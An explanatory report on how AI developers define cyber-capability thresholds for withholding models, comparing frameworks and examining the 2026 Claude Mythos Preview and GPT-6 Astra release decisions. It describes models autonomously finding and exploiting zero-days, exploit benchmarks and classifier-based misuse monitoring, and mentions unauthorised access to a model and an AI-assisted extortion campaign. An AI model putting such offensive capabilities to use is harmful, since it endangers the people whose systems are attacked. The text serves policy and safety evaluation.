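# Deciding When an AI Model's Cyber Capabilities Are Too Dangerous for Public Release: Criteria in Words and Criteria in Numbers

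## What a release threshold for cyber capabilities is

A release threshold for cyber capabilities is the criterion an AI developer uses to decide whether a model is too good at attacking computer systems to release to the public. Developers usually state the criterion in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. Two developers had to apply their criteria in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April because of its hacking ability, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the highest cyber threshold in its framework.

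A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold if the model has adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model at the High level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. A model at the next level, Critical, must also have them during development.

### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of one. Defenders who want to fix a vulnerability and attackers who want to use it both start by reading the program, looking for places where it might behave in ways its programmers did not intend, and testing whether it does. Defenders then write a patch, which corrects the software, and attackers write an exploit. Defenders also write exploits, because a working exploit is the best proof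 that a flaw is serious. Security specialists call these skills dual-use.

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. Its researchers attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model substantially better at both patching and exploiting flaws. When Anthropic presented *Project Glasswing*, its programme of restricted access to the model, it explained that a model that can deeply understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in it. If this account is right, a developer cannot easily build a strong programming model without the dangerous skill, but it can still control who uses the model and for what.

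CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI credits a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, with helping to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The company has sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers, along with proposed patches. The maintainers can use those findings to fix the kernel, but anyone else who had the exploits before the patches reached users could break into machines with them.

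Timing upsets the balance between attackers and defenders. Just Security notes that organisations have long taken weeks or months to install a patch after its release, whereas a model like Mythos Preview could turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack within minutes or hours. Schools, hospitals and utilities often run old systems for which no patch exists. Developers therefore see value in giving defenders the model first. Anthropic hopes for a "durable advantage" for defenders, and OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. Just Security cautions that restricting release only gains time, because other developers are likely to reach the same level.

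Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them also pose different risks. By Just Security's figures, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, partly because writing a good exploit takes scarce expert time. A model that does that work cheaply removes this constraint. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say their greatest concern at Anthropic was Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and combine those into complete attacks.

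### Flaws, targets and test settings

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. The term is also used more loosely. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, includes one definition that requires a flaw to become public before the vendor knows about it and another that requires only that it become public before a fix is available. A flaw that the vendor knows about but hasn't yet fixed can count as a zero-day under the second definition but not the first.

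A known vulnerability is one that somebody has already disclosed. TechTarget reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, gives vendors up to 90 days to patch a typical flaw before publishing it, and seven days or fewer if criminals are already using it. After publication, users' safety depends on how fast they install the patch, so a model that exploits only known vulnerabilities can still do considerable damage. Known flaws also make test results harder to interpret, because a model may have read about them during training and may succeed partly from memory.

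A hardened target is a system with current patches and strong protections, but frameworks often don't specify how strong. OpenAI's framework refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at the High level and "hardened" ones at Critical, without listing the protections either phrase implies. Meta's framework comes closer to a definition by giving the example of an environment that is "fully patched, MFA-protected", as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). MFA, or multi-factor authentication, requires more than a password to log in.

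Evaluators also need somewhere to run an attack without harming anyone. A cyber range is an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, including its systems, tools and applications. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes how ranges are normally used to train staff and test products. For an AI model, a range tests whether it can complete a whole chain of attack steps, which it may fail to do even if it is excellent at finding single flaws.

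### The release options

The most cautious choice is not to release the model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Astra as one of the models OpenAI held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model kept in-house still carries some risk because the company's staff and test systems run it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

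A developer can instead give the model only to partners it selects. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Outsiders can still get access. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors.

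Access for vetted users is wider, because the developer admits customers who meet its conditions. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing, in which a client hires specialists to attack its systems. CNA reports that a few selected customers received the model first and that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers over the following weeks.

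With general access under safeguards, anyone can use the model, but the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, uses automatic filters to block other harmful requests, and watches for misuse. Developers can combine this option with the narrower ones. For example, OpenAI planned to make Astra broadly available but let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them.

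The last option is to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A wrong decision does the most harm here because every other option leaves the developer some room to correct a mistake by closing accounts or tightening filters. OpenAI's framework lists releasing the weights among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date, and it calls for tests on a version with additional training if the weights will become public.

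### Words or numbers, capability or risk

One way thresholds differ is in how they are stated. A functional threshold describes in words something the model can do, without fixing a measurement or cut-off in advance. A quantitative threshold specifies beforehand what evaluators will measure, under which conditions, and which value counts as crossing the threshold.

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, regardless of the harm that follows, while a risk threshold is based on the probability and size of harm. Capability is only one input to risk, so the same model poses a different risk when only fifty software companies can use it than when anyone can download it for free.

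A release threshold can be stated in words or in numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as a risk threshold in words. Its numerical version sets a limit of Y percentage points on how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of economic damage.

| | In words | In numbers |
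|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can exploit zero-days in many hardened systems. | The model exploits zero-days in at least 10 of 20 named systems, under fixed test conditions. |
| Risk | The risk of a severe cyberattack after release is low. | Release raises the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion by at most 0.1 percentage points. |

Older industries often set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable". AI developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead, and describe them in words.

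A threshold can include a number and still not belong in the right-hand column. Jackson and colleagues collected developers' attempts to set numerical thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its threshold at a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of discovering new zero-days at least tenfold, but didn't specify the test or the starting cost. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework had a similar figure, a more than twofold time saving on key cyber tasks, which the company later dropped. xAI defined a catastrophic event as one that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This gives the size of the harm but not its probability, and a numerical risk threshold needs both.

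Keeping the two differences separate matters because each raises its own objection. Jackson and colleagues object that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" are open to subjective readings, and that capability alone gives an incomplete picture of risk. A developer that replaces its wording with a test score answers only the first objection, while one that promises to keep risk "low" answers only the second.

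### One criterion, written both ways

A criterion stated in words might be that the model finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems without human help. This is close to one of the two parts of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

To apply the numerical threshold, evaluators test the model on *n* named current systems, within a budget *b* and with no expert hints. They run the model several times on each system *i* and record *s*ᵢ, the share of runs that end in a working zero-day exploit. The model has crossed the threshold if *s*ᵢ is at least a chosen share *p* for at least *k* of the *n* systems.

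The developer has to make five choices to write the numerical version, all of which the words leave open:

- Which systems go on the list. "Hardened" could cover an up-to-date web browser or an office network with sensible settings. The list needs names, versions and configurations.
- How many systems make "many", which is the value of *k*.
- How much the model may spend on computing, time and repeated attempts, and with which tools. The wording has no term for this. It hides in the verb, since what a model "finds" for $100 and what it finds for $100,000 may be far apart.
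- What counts as human help. Pointing the model to the faulty part of a program is plainly a hint, and restarting a run that has stalled is arguable.
- How reliable the model must be, which is the value of *p*.

The choice of *p*, the required success rate, can change the verdict. Suppose a hypothetical test gives the model ten runs on each of 20 systems, and the threshold is *k* = 10 systems. The model succeeds in at least five runs on 6 of the systems, in one to four runs on another 7, and never on the remaining 7. If *p* is one half, 6 systems count and the model is below the threshold. If *p* is one tenth, 13 count and it is above. An expert panel applying a criterion in words could defend either verdict on the same evidence. A higher *p* makes release easier, even though it sounds stricter. An attacker may not care about reliability, because a method that works in one run out of ten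 has about an 88 percent chance of working at least once in twenty independent runs (1 − 0.9²⁰).

A developer that sets numerical criteria still has to make judgements, but it makes them before anyone has seen the results, when nobody knows which values would let the model through. However, the numbers cover only what the developer thought to include. A list of current systems becomes more outdated with every software update, and a model that fails against all of them may succeed against one that nobody listed. A criterion worded in general terms still applies in that case. It also allows a verdict that a pass mark alone does not, such as OpenAI's in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra.

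### The order of the decision

Koessler and colleagues propose that a developer first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out the capability level at which risk would exceed it. OpenAI's framework starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and words the threshold to match. The developer then chooses tests and decides which results will count as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's automated tests have indicative thresholds, which are scores that suggest a model has crossed the capability threshold but don't prove it.

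The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper investigation. If the model has crossed it, staff identify how the planned release could cause harm, match safeguards to each way, and estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards and access limits in place. The advisory group recommends for or against the release or proposes other conditions, such as limiting it to fewer users. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of its board oversees it. For major releases, the company has committed to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons, which outsiders must rely on to check the conclusion.

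## Stating the criterion in words

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Setting thresholds for those threats can still be difficult, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Some developers had not set any by January 2026, when Jackson and colleagues surveyed the industry. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a threshold.

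### The published thresholds

The table condenses the wordings of six developers. Those for Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta come from Jackson and colleagues' survey, and the companies may have revised them since. "Uplift" means how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it.

| Developer and framework | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
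| | Critical | Find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no "human intervention"; or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
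| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 (superseded) | None given | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 | – | No cyber threshold |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical | Give "material uplift", beyond other public research or tools, that lets a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
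| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | High | Give "meaningful uplift" to a low- to medium-skilled attacker in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| | Critical | Give meaningful uplift to a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major vulnerabilities; or enable a well-resourced expert to carry out new, effective strategies against hardened targets |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cyber 1 | Automate the full compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice |
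| | Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
| | Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through long-running scams at scale |

The labels don't match across companies. Amazon's Critical level, at which a moderately skilled person can find and exploit new vulnerabilities, is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

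OpenAI has kept its wording since April 2025. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. This framework has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition. Tier 2 adapts the High definition and adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". Tier 1 covers help that is no better than public resources, or technical help with known attack methods. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds" but attaches no test or score to any of them.

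The two documents also define severe harm differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The newer document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI marks the top level in both documents with the same sentence about zero-days, although their thresholds for financial harm differ more than a hundredfold.

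OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Three months later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI was still using the Critical label when it released GPT-6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

Anthropic removed cyber from the thresholds in its main safety policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, and automated research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic's (2026) change notes for versions 3.1 to 3.3, the last published in May, list no new cyber threshold. Anthropic instead covers cyber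 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Californian law requires it to publish. Anthropic says the framework uses tiers to evaluate models on cyber offence and several other risks. Jackson and colleagues add that novelty, persistence and the extent of automation affect the cyber tiers.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, the table of thresholds in its best-known policy had no entry for cyber capabilities. This may be because Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". But the company has since proposed regulation that counts large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities among four catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

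### The parts of a threshold

Developers build these sentences from a small set of parts, which Jackson and colleagues call threshold elements, and one of these is the attacker's skill. Thresholds about low-skilled attackers reflect a worry that far more people could attempt an attack if a model made it easy. Thresholds about experts reflect a worry about how severe the worst attack could become. Microsoft's Critical level covers both kinds of attacker. OpenAI's Critical level mentions no attacker because it describes a model that carries out the attack itself. Jackson and colleagues list Google DeepMind among the developers concerned with highly skilled attackers, although the sentence they quote from its framework doesn't mention an attacker either.

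Novelty and zero-days often appear together but are different. Someone can check with the software's maintainers whether a flaw is a zero-day, which is largely a matter of fact, but an expert has to judge whether a strategy is novel by comparing it with past attacks. OpenAI includes novelty on the grounds that new methods are "unpredictable and scarce", so defenders have not prepared for them.

The criteria vary widely in the targets they cover. G42, an Emirati AI company, includes attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage, so a fairly weak model might cross its threshold. Microsoft mentions critical infrastructure, and Meta mentions a well-defended corporate network.

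The last two elements are the number of attack stages and the degree of automation. A complete attack on a company may involve getting into the network, gaining wider permissions, moving between machines and stealing data. A model could advise an expert at every stage without performing any of them, or perform one stage without help and fail at the next. Jackson and colleagues find that the thresholds of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft include multi-stage operations, but only those of OpenAI and Meta include automation of the complete chain. Meta also requires the automated attack to be either quick or much cheaper than the same service on the black market.

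How a developer joins the elements of a threshold matters as much as which ones it picks. A threshold gets harder to reach with each element added by "and" and easier with each alternative added by "or". OpenAI's High level introduces two kinds of automation with the word "including", which makes them examples, so a model that removed some other bottleneck to attacks at scale would also qualify. The first half of the Critical level instead requires every element at once. The model must produce functional exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, without human involvement.

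### OpenAI's Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first concerns zero-day exploits, and an assessor has to decide what most of its words mean before using any test result to judge whether a model meets it.

The condition begins with a "tool-augmented" model, and OpenAI's instructions for testing one are fairly clear. Testers should use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). They also treat any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

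The framework doesn't specify what makes an exploit "functional". The term could include exploits that only crash a program, or it could be limited to those that let the attacker run commands on the machine. Most specialists would use the narrower definition.

The phrase "all severity levels" is odder, because read literally it excludes a model that exploits only the most severe flaws. Specialists grade flaws from low to critical by the damage an attacker could do with them. OpenAI can hardly intend the literal meaning, and the sensible reading is "up to and including the most severe". The assessor must still decide whether a single exploit of the most severe kind is enough, and whether the model must exploit flaws of every severity on each system or only across all the systems together.

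The assessor has to decide what counts as one system before deciding how many are "many". Several browsers may share one engine, the component that displays web pages and runs their code, so an exploit for that engine might count as one success or several. If the unit is the installed machine, one flaw in a widely used operating system already affects millions. OpenAI's description of the associated harm doesn't help, because it refers to exploits for "all software", which is much broader than "many systems".

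The word "hardened" also needs interpreting. OpenAI doesn't specify which protections a hardened system must have, and the assessor must also decide where the attacker starts. Breaking into a machine from the internet is usually much harder than gaining extra permissions on one where the attacker already has an account. A fully patched test machine that nobody is watching is hardened in only one sense, because a real organisation may also have staff who watch for intruders and respond to them.

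"Real-world critical systems" could mean the computers that run a power station, or the software that such places depend on. OpenAI's examples of what is at stake are military and industrial systems and its own infrastructure. It tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, which fit the second, broader meaning better.

In every test a person chooses the target, starts the run and checks the result, although the phrase "without human intervention" seems absolute. In September 2026 OpenAI explained the threshold to the public as exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs an expert's correction at one step in ten would meet this looser standard but not the original one. OpenAI quoted the formal definition further down the same page and did not comment on the difference.

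The second condition is about complete attacks. An instruction to steal a company's designs might count as a "high level desired goal", but assessors could disagree about whether it still counts if it also lists the servers to try. "Novel strategies" is harder to judge, because most attacks recombine known methods. OpenAI's examples of novel operations involve new zero-days or new ways of controlling compromised machines. If one new zero-day makes a whole strategy novel, a model that is good at finding flaws is already partway to meeting both conditions.

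If just four of these phrases have two defensible readings each, the definition has sixteen versions (2⁴). Two honest assessors with the same results could then disagree because they chose different versions.

### The case for words

Even so, there are good reasons to state a threshold in words, mainly that words can name the ability people fear, whereas a test measures something close to it. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies. A model may do well on a set of prepared exercises and then fail on a large, messy program. It may also fail the exercises for a trivial reason, such as a badly configured tool, and still be dangerous. If the threshold is a score, the developer has to accept the wrong answer in both cases, whereas a threshold in words lets assessors overrule the test.

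A criterion stated in words also stays usable longer than a test. OpenAI applied its 2025 definition of Critical, unchanged in substance, in August and September 2026. But it had to replace a test within a single assessment, building new exploit tasks for Astra from recently disclosed flaws because the older ones might have been in the model's training data.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. Anthropic later switched to tasks it considered a stronger test, then acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. In the 2024 revision, the company stopped prescribing evaluations. It argued that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it cannot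 yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

A criterion in words can also cover attack routes that nobody foresaw, which a fixed list of systems or tasks cannot do. OpenAI's phrase "novel strategies" and the phrase "including but not limited to" in Anthropic's old cyber wording leave room for such routes. This advantage is probably the hardest to reproduce with numbers.

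The argument from durability is weaker than it looks, because a sentence can stay the same for years while the people who apply it gradually change what they accept as satisfying it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. The people who write a criterion can also choose the wrong ability. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made it only a checkpoint for further testing, having concluded that the ability, at the level described, didn't call for those safeguards.

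### Five criticisms and their replies

Critics have been especially doubtful about cyber thresholds. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic was "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber". Jackson and colleagues make the most systematic objections, which they apply to the whole industry.

Jackson and colleagues argue that developers concentrate too much on novel capabilities and threats. A fully automated break-in at a company with state-of-the-art defences would be terrible, but they think it is unlikely for now. Meanwhile, AI makes ordinary attacks cheaper. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. Jackson and colleagues mention no zero-day in their account of the campaign. They would break thresholds into elements that developers can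 monitor separately, so that developers can notice gradual change.

A defender of the frameworks can answer that these thresholds exist to prevent the most severe harm, and that account bans and routine monitoring are the right tools for lesser harms. OpenAI takes this position on harms below its severity bar. Its High level also explicitly addresses the volume of existing kinds of attack, and Meta has a threshold for scams. The criticism therefore applies more to OpenAI's Critical level and Meta's first two levels than to either framework as a whole. It is still partly valid, because many small attacks can add up to a large loss even if none of them looks severe.

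The objection to yes-or-no cut-offs is that they discard information. Suppose an expert panel thinks there is a 45 percent chance that one model has crossed the line and a 5 percent chance that another has. A rule of "more likely than not" treats both models the same. Jackson and colleagues would rather estimate likelihoods using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain factors by their probabilities. But a company still has to decide whether to release a model, and it can't base that decision on a probability until someone sets how high is too high. Developers can also soften the cut-off by using several levels, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. The need to decide justifies having a cut-off, but it gives a developer no reason to withhold the panel's 45 percent estimate.

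Vague qualifiers are the most visible problem. Microsoft refers to "meaningful" uplift, Amazon to "material" uplift, and OpenAI to "reasonably" hardened targets. Jackson and colleagues fear that such flexible definitions will lead to "ever-shifting thresholds". Google DeepMind's "sufficient" is slightly different because it is tied to a specific outcome, additional expected harm at severe scale. That makes it close to a risk threshold in words, and the difficulty becomes estimating the harm.

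The best defence of vague terms is that law relies on them too. Courts decide case by case what "reasonable care" means, without attaching a number to it. Developers could do the same, but only if they publish their reasoning in enough detail for others to compare later decisions with earlier ones.

A developer can also fix an ambiguous criterion once somebody points out the problem. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose the first meaning in a revision less than six weeks after the policy took effect. The ambiguous phrase already contained numbers, so using numbers alone would not have prevented the ambiguity.

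Jackson and colleagues object that most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI. Danger can then build up in steps that each look small. If each new model makes attackers 20 percent more productive than the last one did, and a developer regards only a gain of at least 50 percent as meaningful, no model meets that threshold. But after five releases, attackers are about two and a half times as productive as at the start (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

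Comparing a model with existing AI does show what its release would change. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects people less. Some developers also use baselines that don't depend on earlier models. Meta compares certain attacks with black-market prices and the time human experts need. OpenAI tracks only dangers that existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce without frontier AI. It uses that test to choose which categories of risk to track, but its High cyber threshold has no baseline date. Its biology threshold does include the 2021 baseline, so OpenAI could do the same for cyber. The company could then use a fixed baseline to determine whether a model is dangerous, and compare the model with its rivals when deciding what to do about it.

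Jackson and colleagues also criticize developers for often failing to say whether they are assessing the model by itself or in the hands of a particular user. For example, they ask whether a model that can supposedly automate attacks on hardened targets does so for a novice or for an expert. A company that tests without expert attackers may underestimate the risk.

Part of the answer is that the missing detail can appear elsewhere in the document. OpenAI's testing rules require evaluators to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the model, and Amazon and Microsoft describe the attacker in the threshold itself. On the strict reading of OpenAI's Critical level, the model works without human intervention, so the user's skill hardly matters. But if Critical only means that no one guides every step, someone may still be guiding some of them, and it matters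 a great deal whether that person is an expert.

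## Two release decisions made on judgement: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could decide whether to release its strongest model from a test score alone. Anthropic's main safety policy contained no cyber threshold, and OpenAI's defined one in words that two careful assessors could interpret differently. Both companies ran many tests, but people had to judge what the results meant.

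### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The company applied that policy to assess the risks from chemical and biological weapons, from a model acting against its developer's wishes, and from automated research. It concluded that the overall risk of catastrophe remained low. It also judged, though with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone had access to the model. Nothing in the policy prevented a general release.

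Anthropic's concern about hacking came from testing Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting employees use it widely. An early version became available inside the company on 24 February. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic reasoned that this ability could speed up attacks if anyone could use it, so six weeks after the internal launch it gave the model only to selected defenders.

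Anthropic did not state the rule behind this decision, but it mentions that it is still developing the "necessary safeguards" for future models with general access. That suggests the rule is roughly that only trusted defenders get a model if it would speed up real attacks and safeguards that could prevent them aren't ready. Anthropic did not specify how much faster attacks would have to become, or how good the safeguards would have to be.

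### The evidence on Mythos Preview

The standard benchmarks were of little use in assessing Mythos Preview. One of them, Cybench, consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran the model ten times on each of 35 challenges, and it succeeded every time. The company no longer considers Cybench informative for models this strong.

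CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 across 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 0.67. The improvement is clear, but nobody could tell from these two scores that only one of the models was fit for general release.

A test based on the Firefox browser showed a much larger gap. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to find and fix flaws in version 147. It then gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in that version and asked it to turn them into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The model had five attempts starting from each group, or 250 in total. It earned half a point for a controlled crash and a full point for running code of its own choosing.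 Mythos Preview produced working exploits very reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic first tried this kind of task.

However, almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model started from, so the 250 attempts provide much less evidence than 250 independent tests would. They mostly show that the model could recognise the two most promising flaws and exploit them. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

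The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, and several other defences. Someone attacking a real Firefox user would have to get past these too.

In outside testing, an early snapshot of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security. The snapshot didn't complete a simulation of an industrial control environment, and in a harder test it found no new way out of a "properly configured sandbox with modern patches". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, drew a similar conclusion from its own tests on simulated networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*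 reports that AISI "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

None of the scores measured the ability behind Anthropic's decision, which was discovering a zero-day in real software and exploiting it. Cybench uses prepared puzzles, CyberGym uses known flaws, and the Firefox test began with crashes that another model had already found. Anthropic relied instead on its researchers' own work with Mythos Preview on open-source and closed-source programs, with "minimal human steering". It published an account of this work in a separate technical post, but the system card gave no success rate that readers could check.

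### How Project Glasswing works

The Glasswing partners maintain important software and accepted terms that restrict the model to cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for use of the model.

Anthropic uses automatic classifiers to monitor three categories of use. The first is prohibited use, such as building a computer worm, which would very rarely have an innocent explanation. The second is high-risk dual use, such as exploit development. The third is ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't block any of them, because trusted defenders need the last two for their work. For strong models with general access, it plans to block the first category and, "in many or most cases", the second.

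These plans are the closest thing in the decision to a published rule. A future customer can learn from them which kinds of request the company will probably refuse, but not how capable a model must be before the refusals apply.

### Were the claims exaggerated?

Sceptics thought Anthropic was overstating the danger. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. The most thorough attempt to check is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI gathered the public evidence two months after the announcement and considered finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

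For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Because the intervals overlap, the size of the gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain from the index alone. Epoch nevertheless regards Mythos Preview as much better at developing exploits, and it also had reports from Anthropic's work on real software that supported this conclusion.

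The sceptics' comparison with GPT-5.5 was partly a misunderstanding. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a considerably stronger one in April. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher. The outside tests in Anthropic's own system card also used an early snapshot, so they may understate what the partners' version could do.

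The absence of a catastrophe after the GPT-5.5 launch is weak evidence about the model's capability. OpenAI had been adding cyber safeguards to its models since February, when it first treated one as High. The absence could mean that the model wasn't dangerous, that the safeguards worked, or that attackers needed more time.

The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. Across 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had just provided a great deal of free computing to look for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money running them. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in a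 given piece of code may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The partners' reports are also mixed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, but the model didn't find any entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models including Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Both companies had early access from Anthropic, so they weren't disinterested judges.

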